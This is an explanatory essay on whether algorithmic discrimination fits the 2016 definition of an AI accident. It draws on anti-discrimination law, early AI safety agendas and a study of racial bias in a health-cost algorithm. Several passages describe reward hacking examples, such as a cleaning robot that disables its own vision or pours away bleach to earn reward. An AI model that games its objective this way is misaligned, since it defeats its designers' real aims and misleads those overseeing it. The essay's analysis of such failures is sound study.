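# Whether algorithmic discrimination counts as an AI accident

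## What do "algorithmic discrimination" and "AI accident" mean?

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system causes, without justification, worse treatment or outcomes for people in a protected group, such as a race or sex. These systems rank job applicants, score borrowers or estimate who will commit another crime. An AI accident, in a sense that goes back to a 2016 research paper, is harmful behaviour by a machine learning system that its designers neither intended nor expected and that results from a fault in design or training. Algorithmic discrimination can look like an accident because few companies set out to build a racist hiring tool, and a company that finds it has one will probably say that something went wrong. Whether it is an accident depends on exactly what the two terms cover and on how such a tool comes to make decisions.

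### How a hiring tool learns to decide

Suppose an employer wants software to pick out promising applicants. Chandola uses a case like this in slides for a university course on machine learning. For each person it hired in the past, the employer has two inputs, grades and an interview score, and one result, the average of the person's later performance reviews. Each past employee is a training example, and that result is the example's label.

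A learning algorithm is a procedure that searches for a formula to turn the inputs into a predicted review. It needs a measure of how bad a formula is. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the simplest common one, which is the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual results. This is the sum of (r(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², where xᵢ stands for the inputs of employee i, yᵢ for the label and r for the formula. A prediction of 3.5 for someone whose reviews averaged 4 adds 0.25 to the total, and a prediction that misses by two points adds 4. The total is the objective function, meaning the quantity the system is trained to minimise (or, in other designs, to maximise).

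The finished formula gives every new applicant a score, but someone still has to choose a threshold, say 3.8, and reject everyone below it. Before statistics can be used to choose that threshold, someone must decide how bad each kind of mistake is. For yes-or-no outcomes, if a wrong yes is as bad as a wrong no, the rule with the fewest errors is to say yes whenever the probability of a good outcome exceeds one half. An employer that considers a bad hire worse than missing a good one should set a higher threshold.

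Race and sex can affect the results of this procedure even though no step mentions them. In Chandola's example, grades correlate with membership of a demographic group, so a formula that rewards grades also sorts people by group to some extent. Deleting the group from the data often doesn't help. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that many weak clues, each only slightly correlated with sex (their example is visits to the website Pinterest), can together reveal it with high accuracy. The label may also be biased, because a performance review is a manager's opinion. If managers have marked one group down for years, a formula that fits their reviews well will mark that group down too.

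### When a difference between groups is discrimination

If the tool passes 40 per cent of the men who apply and 25 per cent of the women, those figures alone don't establish discrimination. First, the word applies only to certain groups. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reserve it for socially salient categories that have served in the past as a basis for "unjustified and systematically adverse treatment", so a tool that turned away smokers would trouble fewer people than one that turned away women. Second, the difference may have a legitimate explanation. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Binns (2018) describes a case where equal rates would do harm. If men reoffend more often than women, forcing a system that predicts reoffending to give both sexes equal results could keep women in prison longer despite their lower risk.

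US law has two doctrines for telling discrimination from mere difference. The first, disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, which is roughly what most people mean by discrimination. An employer that told its programmers to subtract points from women's scores would be engaging in disparate treatment. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, another chapter of the same textbook, explains that courts also accept indirect proof because such open instructions are rare. A rejected applicant can show that she belongs to a protected class and was qualified, and that the job stayed open or went to someone outside the class. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason for rejecting her, and she must prove that the reason is a pretext.

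Disparate impact is the doctrine for practices that look neutral but burden a protected group without sufficient justification. It goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), about an employer that had introduced aptitude tests on the very day the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a practice which excludes Black workers and has no demonstrable relation to job performance is illegal "notwithstanding the employer's lack of discriminatory intent". Congress later wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the part of the Act that deals with employment. Proof goes in three steps:

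1. The plaintiff shows a disproportionate difference in selection rates between groups.
2. The employer may answer that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", in the statute's words.
3. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to an alternative practice that would have served the employer's aims with less discrimination.

The 40 and 25 per cent figures would, at most, get a plaintiff through step one. None of this is specific to software. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, which quotes the statutory test, concerned a transit authority's cutoff score for job applicants, a threshold that the authority had to justify.

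Most complaints about algorithms are complaints of disparate impact. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) explains that developers do not deliberately design most AI systems to discriminate, so a law that covers only intentional discrimination misses much of the harm. Opponents of the doctrine object that it does not require intent. President Trump directed federal agencies in April 2025 to eliminate disparate impact liability from civil rights enforcement. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that would confine the doctrine to practices with "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination", according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026). The opinion binds only the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the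 federal agency that requested it. The National Law Review's *The Death of Disparate Impact?* (2026) stresses that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring such claims. But if courts adopted the Office's view, much unintended discrimination would no longer count as discrimination under federal employment law.

Some philosophers would reach a similar result for a different reason. Binns describes "mental state" accounts, on which discrimination is wrong because of the decision-maker's animosity towards a group or preference for another. On these accounts, "accidental discrimination" is close to a contradiction in terms. They could still cover some algorithmic discrimination. Designers who negligently overlook a disparity may deserve condemnation much like that owed to people who treat others unequally on purpose, and a model trained on past human judgements may carry forward the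 ill will of the people who made them. Still, Binns concludes that these accounts do not transfer naturally to algorithms. A definition based on unjustified effects, like that of disparate impact, leaves the question of intent to be investigated in each case.

### What the 2016 paper means by an accident

The term "AI accident" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wanted to move discussion of AI risk from speculation about superintelligent machines to problems that could be studied with the systems of the time. The paper describes an accident in three ways that don't quite agree.

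"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines accidents in its abstract as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design of real-world AI ...", and its conclusion repeats this almost word for word. The introduction keeps "unintended and harmful" but replaces poor design with a list of mistakes: choosing the wrong objective function, taking too little care over the learning process, or making some other implementation error. The second section describes an accident more loosely, as a case where a designer had a certain objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built and deployed for it "produced harmful and unexpected results".

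Read together, the three wordings yield four conditions:

- The system's behaviour did harm.
- Its designers did not intend the harm.
- They did not expect it.
- The harm is traceable to a fault in design or training.

Amodei and colleagues never present these conditions as a checklist, and someone who wanted a wider notion of accident could reasonably drop one. Harm appears in all three wordings. Lack of intention is explicit in the abstract and the introduction, and implicit in the contrast between what the designer had in mind and what resulted. The design fault is explicit in the same two places, and in the second section it comes right after the definition, when they sort problems by where in the process things went wrong. Only the last of the three wordings includes "unexpected".

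That one word can change whether a case counts as an accident. Imagine that the hiring tool's designers test it before release, see that it passes far fewer women than men for no good reason, and release it anyway because fixing it would take a month. They don't want the disparity, and it serves no purpose of theirs. The harm is therefore unintended, at least in the ordinary sense that a side effect someone foresees and tolerates isn't part of their aim. But they expected it, so the case may well be an accident by the abstract's wording but is not one by the second section's.

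"Unexpected" is most sensibly read as meaning that the designers did not expect the harm, even if it would have been obvious to someone who stopped to think. It can't mean that nobody could have foreseen the harm, because one of the paper's own examples is a cleaning robot that meets pets for the first time and tries to wash them with soap, "leading to predictably bad results". In cases of discrimination, outsiders often say that any competent person should have known. Even if they are right, the harm can still meet the condition.

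All three wordings are also written from the builder's point of view. Whether an event is an accident depends on what the designer wanted and anticipated, not on what the rejected applicant wanted or anticipated, or on whether a dozen other employers have already treated her the same way. She matters to the definition only through the word "harmful", and Amodei and colleagues don't say who is to judge harm. (They come closest in a passage on side effects, where they write that the real aim is to avoid harming the interests of other agents, including humans.) Nor do they say whose intentions and expectations count when several parties are responsible for a system. A vendor may train the hiring formula and an employer may set the threshold, and one of them may know about a disparity that would surprise the other.

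"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" distinguishes three sources of accidents. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective function, which leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Or the designer may know the right objective, or at least have a way to evaluate it, such as asking a person, but evaluating it often is impractical, and the system extrapolates badly from the few checks it gets. Or the objective may be right, but the system learns badly because it has too little data, badly chosen data, or too simple a model. Amodei and colleagues place five research problems within these sources and illustrate each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

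| Source of the accident | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Rewarded for an office free of messes, the robot disables its own vision |
| Right objective, too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | The robot has to treat a stray phone differently from a stray sweet wrapper, and can't keep asking whose it is |
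| Right objective, poor data or learning | Safe exploration | While trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Right objective, poor data or learning | Distributional shift | Habits learned in an office prove dangerous on a factory floor |

None of these mishaps involves a protected group, but the hiring tool went through the same stages. Its developers made agreement with performance reviews the objective, settled for reviews because closely studying each employee's work would have cost too much, and decided that data on past employees was good enough.

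### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about bias and AI safety often go wrong because the participants are answering different questions. One question is whether discrimination is an accident. The four conditions help answer it, and the answer can vary by case because it depends on what the particular designers wanted and knew.

Whether discrimination belongs to the field of AI safety is a separate question about how researchers divide up their work. Amodei and colleagues list fairness separately from accidents, under the heading "Related Problems in Safety". The same list includes attacks on machine learning systems and deliberate misuse of them, neither of which is accidental. So a harm can be a safety problem without being an accident, and showing that a biased system meets all four conditions for an accident does not show that safety researchers should be the ones to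 fix it.

Calling a harm an accident under the 2016 definition does not excuse the company responsible. The definition includes harm from a careless learning process, and carelessness is one of the most common grounds for blame. A driver who hits a cyclist while looking at his phone has had an accident and is still at fault. Critics of the word worry, with some reason, that companies will use it as an excuse, because people use "it was an accident" that way in everyday speech.

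## Where did the AI safety agendas of 2016 put fairness, and why?

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions fairness twice, first in the introduction and then in a survey of related work near the end. In the introduction, Amodei and colleagues list the concerns that had accompanied recent progress in AI, including privacy, security, fairness, economic effects and military use. They "strongly support" work on fairness and several of the others, but their paper is about accidents, which they call "another class of problem".

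The survey has four parts. The first three cover engineers who verify the safety of physical systems such as aircraft collision avoidance, academics and non-profits who worry about the long-term future of AI, and earlier public calls for safety research. The fourth, "Related Problems in Safety", lists six topics: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. Each topic gets one question and a few references. The question for fairness is "How can we make sure ML [machine learning] systems don't discriminate?" Amodei and colleagues remark that many of the topics "are closely related to or overlap with the issue of accidents", but they don't specify which ones.

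It is unclear whether this puts fairness outside safety or only outside accidents. The heading suggests the latter, but the paper notes early on that public discussion often refers to reducing accident risk as "AI safety", and in that sense fairness falls outside safety. This ambiguity probably did little harm in a research agenda, but it makes the paper a poor authority for settling whether bias is a safety issue.

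Six works stand behind the entry on fairness:

- *Discrimination-aware Data Mining*, by Pedreshi, Ruggieri and Turini, from a data mining conference in 2008
- *Fairness through Awareness*, by Dwork and colleagues, from a theoretical computer science conference in 2012
- *Learning Fair Representations*, by Zemel and colleagues, from a machine learning conference in 2013
- *Learning Fair Classifiers*, by Zafar and colleagues, from 2015
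- *The Hidden Cost of Efficiency*, by Adebayo, Kagal and Pentland, from 2015, on fairness and discrimination in predictive modelling
- *Hiring by Algorithm*, by Ajunwa and colleagues, from 2016, on predicting and preventing disparate impact

These works are about data mining, classifiers and predictive models, not robots or game-playing agents. The last addresses the case of the hiring tool and uses the legal term for it. Amodei and colleagues therefore knew that discrimination was a technical problem in their own field when they listed fairness separately, whatever their reason for doing so.

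### How other documents of the time drew the line

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), one of the earlier calls for safety research that they cite, first appeared in a magazine in 2015 and was the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. It does not discuss discrimination by automated systems. Race and gender come up once, in a passage on jobs, where the three researchers warn that automation may concentrate income and that the resulting gap may fall along lines of race, class and gender. The passage is about who loses work to machines and does not cover how machines treat applicants. The discussion of law and ethics covers liability for self-driving cars, machine ethics, autonomous weapons, privacy and the professional duties of computer scientists.

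Discrimination could have fit under "validity", one of the kinds of research that Russell and colleagues say would make AI robust. Validity means making sure that a system that meets its formal requirements doesn't also have unwanted consequences. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it repeatedly dumps out its dirt and cleans it up again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. A hiring tool that accurately predicts prejudiced performance reviews has a similar defect, at least if the employer wanted to find good workers. But nobody reading the document in 2015 would have learned that such tools were a concern. Both documents mention privacy, security, weapons and economic effects, but only the later one, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", mentions fairness.

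The work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, was even further from hiring tools. Amodei and colleagues describe it as the study, "at a more philosophical level", of safety issues that may arise in very advanced AI, with little application to the machine learning of the day. They cite MIRI papers such as *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. This research is about how an idealised reasoner should think and choose, so protected groups have no obvious place in it.

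The US government treated fairness and safety as separate topics in the same chapter of a White House report. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the National Science and Technology Council in October 2016, has a chapter called "Fairness, Safety, and Governance", with one section on justice, fairness and accountability and another on safety and control. The council associates fairness concerns with AI that officials or companies use to make consequential decisions about people, and safety concerns with AI that they use to control physical equipment. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the report's example of a fairness concern is a model that screens job applicants, has learned from biased past decisions and could perpetuate the bias.

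That principle sorts most cases easily, but some involve both fairness and safety. If a self-driving car braked later for pedestrians with dark skin than for others, that fault would be both a fairness problem and a safety problem. The National Science and Technology Council seems to have recognised that the division was partly one of convenience. Its report states that "at a technical level, the challenges of fairness and safety are related", because in both cases practitioners try to avoid unintended behaviour and to produce evidence that unintended failures are unlikely. Amodei and colleagues had defined accidents in similar language a few months before.

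Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made no such division. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) lists sixteen failures of AI systems between 1959 and 2016, leaving out those caused by hacking or other intentional acts. (The second author seems to be a joke.) The list includes image-tagging software that labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015 and software for predicting reoffending that, in the paper's words, "acted racist" in 2016. It also includes a factory robot that killed a man and a fatal crash of a self-driving car. A failure didn't have to hurt anyone to be included, since the list also has a Go program of world-champion standard that lost a game.

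In every entry, a system failed to do what people built it to do. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker generalise that "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X", and use the rule to predict, among other things, that employee screening software "will be systematically biased and thus hire low performers". The harm in that prediction falls on the employer. They don't mention any protected group, and a tool that turned away good women while picking excellent men would falsify the second half of the prediction. On this account, discrimination is a safety problem only when it is a malfunction. The rule doesn't cover a system that discriminates but does its job well, unless treating groups fairly was part of the job.

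In a sequel, *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) sorted failures by the human intention behind them. They called a failure accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it and negligent if people didn't foresee it but could have. Both kinds would count as unexpected in the 2016 sense of accident, so their "accidental" is a much narrower term. They coded the gorilla labels as negligent, but coded COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, and a sexist hiring tool at Amazon as accidental.

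Scott and Yampolskiy admit that such codings are partly subjective, but their coding of Amazon's hiring tool is odd. By the end of 2016, Yampolskiy had himself predicted biased screening software, the White House had published nearly the same example, and Ajunwa and colleagues had written a paper on how to predict and prevent it. Perhaps Amazon's engineers began before any of this was in print, but "could not reasonably have been foreseen" is a demanding standard, and Scott and Yampolskiy don't argue that the case meets it.

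Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, brought discrimination into safety more thoroughly, because he started from a general engineering definition of safety rather than from malfunction. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines safety as the reduction of risk and uncertainty about harmful events. An unwanted outcome is harmful only if its severity for people exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected severity when the probabilities are known. Uncertainty is not knowing them, for example because the people in the training data may differ from the people the system will judge.

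He then divides applications into two types. Type A applications support decisions that can profoundly affect someone's life, such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing. Type B applications make low-stakes decisions at large scale, such as how much to compress a video stream, which news story to put at the top of a web page, or which speech sound a recording contains. Type A systems also tend to have more uncertainty, because they make fewer predictions and their training data may not be representative, while a web portal can test its choices on billions of clicks. Safety is therefore most important for the systems that most often draw complaints of discrimination.

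Varshney even has an engineering term for fairness. A safety factor in mechanical engineering is the ratio between the greatest load that a structure can bear and the load for which its engineers designed it. Disparate impact, he suggests, gives rise to "a different sort of safety factor", a limit on how much worse the risk of harm may be for a protected group:

(expected harm to a member of the protected group) ÷ (expected harm to anyone else) ≤ 5/4

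If wrong decisions cost other borrowers 10 units each on average, they may cost members of the protected group 12.5 at most. The first version of the formula had a slip in it. Varshney took over the four-fifths rule from the study of disparate impact and set a minimum of 4/5. That makes sense when the ratio compares rates of selection, but for harm it would only stop the protected group from doing much better than everyone else. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, a longer treatment that they revised in 2017, have the limit the right way round. (In both papers the formula totals the harm over each group without dividing by the group's size, so a small minority would pass too easily. From the surrounding text they evidently mean the risk per person.)

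Varshney and Alemzadeh's longer paper describes a system from their own work that helped decide on loans for solar panels for the rural poor in India. The application form included the applicant's surname, which in that region strongly indicates religion and caste. Using it made the predictions a couple of percentage points more accurate but the results less fair. They call fairness "the true cost in the problem from society's perspective". They add that dropping the surname wouldn't be enough, just as deleting sex from the hiring data often isn't, but that a margin on the accuracy for each group makes the system fairer.

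They don't count all discrimination as a safety matter, however. They class online advertising as a data product, along with spam filters and media recommendations. Someone who sees adverts for lower-paying jobs may end up with a worse life, they concede, but they "do not view such a delayed and only hypothetical consequence as a safety issue". This is the weakest step in their argument. The loss is hypothetical for any one person, but if an advertiser shows the better job to a million men and hardly any women, some women who would have taken it will almost certainly miss it. Disparate impact concerns rates across a group, so applying a threshold to each outcome separately will tend to overlook it.

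### Why "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists fairness separately

Amodei and colleagues give no reason for listing fairness among related topics. They say that a thorough overview of those topics is beyond the scope of their paper, but that explains only why the entry on fairness is short. For their own list, they wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today and relevant to the cutting edge", and they wanted to discuss accidents without invoking superintelligent machines. They also name trends that they think make accidents more pressing: the promise of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and collecting rewards; more complex agents and environments; and growing autonomy. Any connection between these remarks and the treatment of fairness is an inference.

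Fairness already had its own researchers, which at most made it easier to leave the topic to them. The six references are consistent with this explanation, and so is the list's placement of fairness alongside security and privacy, which also had their own literatures. But a large literature didn't keep other topics off the agenda. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge "a sizable body of prior work" on safe exploration and distributional shift, yet they include both among their five problems and review that work at length.

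"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests a different reason in its passage on autonomy. It says that systems that simply output a recommendation to a person "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm", whereas a machine that controls an industrial process can do harm that people can't necessarily correct or oversee. Hiring scores and forecasts that a prisoner will reoffend are both recommendations. Anyone who believed that such outputs rarely do much damage would have had grounds to treat discrimination as a lesser problem for safety research.

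Amodei and colleagues probably did not believe this about hiring or sentencing. Their example of a mere recommendation is a speech system, and Varshney also puts speech transcription among the low-stakes applications, while counting sentencing among the gravest. He sorts systems by what depends on the output, whereas Amodei and colleagues, in this passage, sort them by whether a person decides what to do with it. Both criteria make a speech recogniser low-risk, but only Varshney's makes a score that a judge reads before passing sentence high-risk. His seems clearly better in that case, because a judge can overrule a score but usually has no way to tell that it is wrong.

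Amodei and colleagues don't keep to the distinction elsewhere in the paper. In the section on distributional shift, they worry about a system that makes a wrong medical diagnosis so confidently that no human checks it, and about a language model that produces offensive text, though neither system controls anything. They also propose an experiment on speech recognition that includes accented speech. They say that autonomy may amplify safety problems but that such problems can exist without it. They focus on supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples as the hiring tool does, as well as on reinforcement learning. The remark about recommendations helps explain why so many of the paper's examples involve robots, but it can't by itself explain why fairness is in a different list.

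Their wish to get away from superintelligence explains even less, since it would have been a good reason to include fairness. Biased software existed in 2016, journalists were reporting on it, and researchers could study it without speculating. John Giannandrea, then the head of AI at Google, drew that conclusion in 2017. According to MIT Technology Review's *Forget Killer Robots*, he said before a Google conference that "The real safety question, if you want to call it that" was that systems given biased data will be biased. He objected to the assumption that AI would leap to a superintelligent system that made humans obsolete, and saw "no technological basis" for thinking this imminent.

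Three of the six people who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had worked at Google Brain, so Google had produced two quite different answers to the same worry about speculation. The paper looked for practical versions of the problem of machines that pursue the wrong goal, while Giannandrea replaced that problem with bias. His "if you want to call it that" suggests that he was borrowing the word "safety" from people he disagreed with, and he did not define it in a way that would include bias. His remark is better evidence of Google's priorities in 2017 than of what safety means.

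A more promising explanation starts from Varshney's observation that the parties to a loan want different things. The applicant wants approval however likely repayment looks, the lender wants to approve only those who are likely to repay, and society wants the system not to discriminate. The usual objective function is based on the lender's aim. A system that serves the lender well but turns down far more people of one caste than can be justified is working as the lender intended, but not when judged by its harm to society. Amodei and colleagues define accidents from the designer's perspective, and from that perspective a system that does what its owner wants but is unfair to others looks like another class of problem.

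This covers only some discrimination. Nobody at Google wanted software that labelled Black people as gorillas, so that case looks like an accident from the designer's side as well. The paper's remark about overlap allows for both possibilities, but nothing in the paper suggests that its list was drawn up with conflicts between lenders and borrowers in mind.

The text of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives more support to a simpler explanation, that its problems were chosen with future systems in mind. The conclusion concedes that people can handle many present-day safety problems with "ad hoc fixes or case-by-case rules", but argues that the trend towards fully autonomous systems calls for a unified approach. The section on side effects likewise prefers a solution that transfers between tasks to a separate fix for each hazard, such as a vase in a robot's path. From this position, discrimination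 can easily look like a case-by-case matter, because treating men and women differently may be justified in medicine but not in lending, and judging each case takes knowledge of the field.

Their background supports the same conclusion. Two of them had written informal posts about AI safety in 2015, which the paper credits as an inspiration: Jacob Steinhardt's *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* and Paul Christiano's *AI Control*. Christiano also had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, whose president, Max Tegmark, was one of the three researchers behind the 2015 priorities, which don't include discrimination by machines. People who came to machine learning safety by this route already had a list of problems that didn't include bias.

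Even this explanation is incomplete, because some fairness researchers also sought general methods, as the title *Learning Fair Representations* suggests. But if it is roughly right, the separate listing reflects what six researchers thought most worth working on as AI grew more autonomous, which is weak evidence about whether a particular case of discrimination was an accident.

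## Can a wrongly chosen objective produce discrimination?

According to Amodei and colleagues, accidents can come from an objective function that leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Such an objective can also produce discrimination, even if every prediction the system makes is correct.

Suppose a hospital wants to give the places in an extra-care programme to the patients who need the most help. Need is hard to measure, so the hospital's software predicts the cost of each patient's care next year, and anyone predicted to cost $8,000 or more gets a place. In group A, each chronic condition, such as diabetes, costs $2,500 a year. Group B gets less care for the same illnesses, so each condition costs $1,750. Assume the software predicts every cost to the dollar.

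| Chronic conditions | Cost in group A | Cost in group B | Who gets a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $7,500 | $5,250 | Nobody |
| 4 | $10,000 | $7,000 | Group A only |
| 5 | $12,500 | $8,750 | Both groups |

A patient in group B must have one more condition than a patient in group A to get the same help. More data would not change this, because the objective function measures only errors in predicted spending, and the predictions already have none.

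A less accurate predictor would be fairer here. Suppose the software had data only on how many conditions each patient had, and both groups had equally many patients at each level of illness. Its best prediction would be the average of the two costs, $2,125 per condition. It would predict $8,500 for anyone with four conditions and admit patients from both groups at that level of illness. If the hospital then added last year's bills to the data, the software would learn which patients cost less than their illnesses suggest, and the gap would return even if the data didn't include group membership.

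Spending is a proxy label in this example, meaning a recorded quantity used in training in place of the one that matters. The manager's reviews in the hiring tool were also a proxy label.

### A health programme that selected patients by cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found much the same thing in a commercial product. US health systems use such products to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which offers dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complicated illnesses. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Outsiders can rarely study these tools properly, but the researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective function, as well as the patients' later medical records.

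The study's main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical spending in the following year from a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

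At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

Someone who checked the algorithm only against its own label would have found hardly anything wrong. A score R is calibrated across two groups for an outcome Y if

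E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white],

which means that people with the same score have the same outcome on average, whichever group they belong to. For spending, this was roughly true. Black patients at the median score went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and in the top 5 per cent of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. For illness it was false. (Calibration is only one of several rival fairness criteria, but here the choice of Y matters before anyone gets to choose between criteria.)

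The two results are compatible because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, a Black patient generated $1,801 less in costs per year, or $1,144 less after also controlling for the particular illnesses. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may have trouble with transport, work or childcare, and that distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients may also contribute. Whatever the causes, they conclude that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

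### What happened when the label changed

The study's best-known figure is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This figure comes from a simulation, not from training the algorithm on a better label. The simulation replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. It used patients' actual illnesses, which no predictor has in advance.

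To see what a different label would do, they trained three new predictors in the same way on two thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table covers the patients whom each predictor scored at or above the 97th percentile. It shows what share of each quantity those patients accounted for and what share of them were Black.

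| Training label | All costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent. This increase is much smaller than the simulated one, but it is the better estimate of what a developer could have achieved by changing the label alone. The patients selected by the new predictor accounted for less of the spending but more of the illness, which presumably fits the purpose of a programme for the sick.

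The hospital's doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random from the same score bands. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from those bands would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent. This is another reason to doubt that systems that only make recommendations do little harm.

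Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the algorithm or its maker in the study, as Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* noted, but they contacted the company. The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then kept the algorithm's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions. In 2019 the researchers were still working with the company, unpaid, on a version it could put into use.

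The replication matters because the original sample came from a single hospital, whose patients might have been unusual. The repair shows where the fault was, since it required neither a new learning method nor adding race to the inputs.

### Why a choice of target can discriminate without intent

The general argument is older than the hospital study. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a law review article, Barocas and Selbst (2016) argue that solving the problem will take more than "best efforts to stamp out prejudice and bias". They had already explained why in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), which they prepared together for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. An employer asks for software that finds "good" employees, but a learning algorithm needs one specific, measurable quantity, so someone has to decide how to measure "good". Reasonable people will disagree about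 how to do this, and some measures can disadvantage a protected group more than others. The programmers may never notice that their choice has this effect.

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the example of an employer who wants personable sales staff. Personableness is hard to define, so the employer uses predicted sales figures instead. If its managers have always given women the poorer sales territories, accurate sales figures will understate how good the women are, just as accurate medical bills understated how ill the Black patients were.

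Passi and Barocas distinguish several ways the target can cause problems. The quality the employer wants may be unevenly distributed between groups. Choosing such a target can be defensible, but it is harder to defend if another target would serve the business equally well with less disparity. Or the target may measure the quality less accurately for one group, as when police software uses arrests to stand for crime. Medical spending has the same flaw. The bills recorded spending correctly, but spending was a worse measure of need for Black patients than for white ones. Passi and Barocas also mention targets that are harder to predict for some groups, which is a problem with data as much as with objectives.

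Inaccurate labels are particularly hard to detect because developers normally test a system on data labelled the same way as the training data. If arrests overstate crime in one neighbourhood, they overstate it in the test set too, so a system that repeats the error appears accurate. The hospital researchers detected the problem only because they could compare the scores with something other than spending.

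None of this requires bad motives. An employer could deliberately choose a target because it tracks race, but Barocas and Selbst think this will be rare, since ordinary discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer gains little from hiding it this way. A designer can try to predict a definition's disparate impact before adopting it, and they think the impact can't be avoided otherwise. Some companies were already considering such effects. Evolv, which made software to predict which employees would soon quit, found that distance between home and work was one of the best predictors, but left it out because it knew that where people live is closely connected with race.

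### Side effects, reward hacking or costly oversight?

If the hospital's algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest need, its objective was wrong. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes more specific problems, some of which fit this case better than others.

A negative side effect occurs when the objective covers one task and, in the paper's terms, "implicitly expresses indifference" to everything else. The cost objective did not account for how illness was distributed among the people with high scores. But the vase that the robot knocks over has nothing to do with its task of moving a box, whereas giving a very sick patient a low score is a failure at the task itself. The discrimination counts as a negative side effect only if the real task was to forecast spending, because patients' needs would then fall outside the task, as the vase does.

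The paper's remedies for side effects would also work badly here. One is to penalise the system for changing its environment, which assumes that the environment is already fairly good and that most disruptions make it worse. For the Black patients, the existing distribution of care was the source of the problem, and an algorithm that changed as little as possible would leave it in place. Another, learning about the interests of everyone affected and avoiding harm to them, is closer to what the case needs, but Amodei and colleagues concede that practical systems were a long way from doing this in general.

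Reward hacking fits the hospital's algorithm worst. The cleaning robot could earn its reward by disabling its own vision, but the algorithm only estimated bills and could not alter them. A milder version is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In the paper's example, a designer notices that cleaning uses up bleach and rewards a robot for using it, so the robot pours bleach down the drain. Optimisation breaks a correlation there that held under ordinary conditions, whereas spending was already a poor measure of Black patients' need long before anyone optimised anything.

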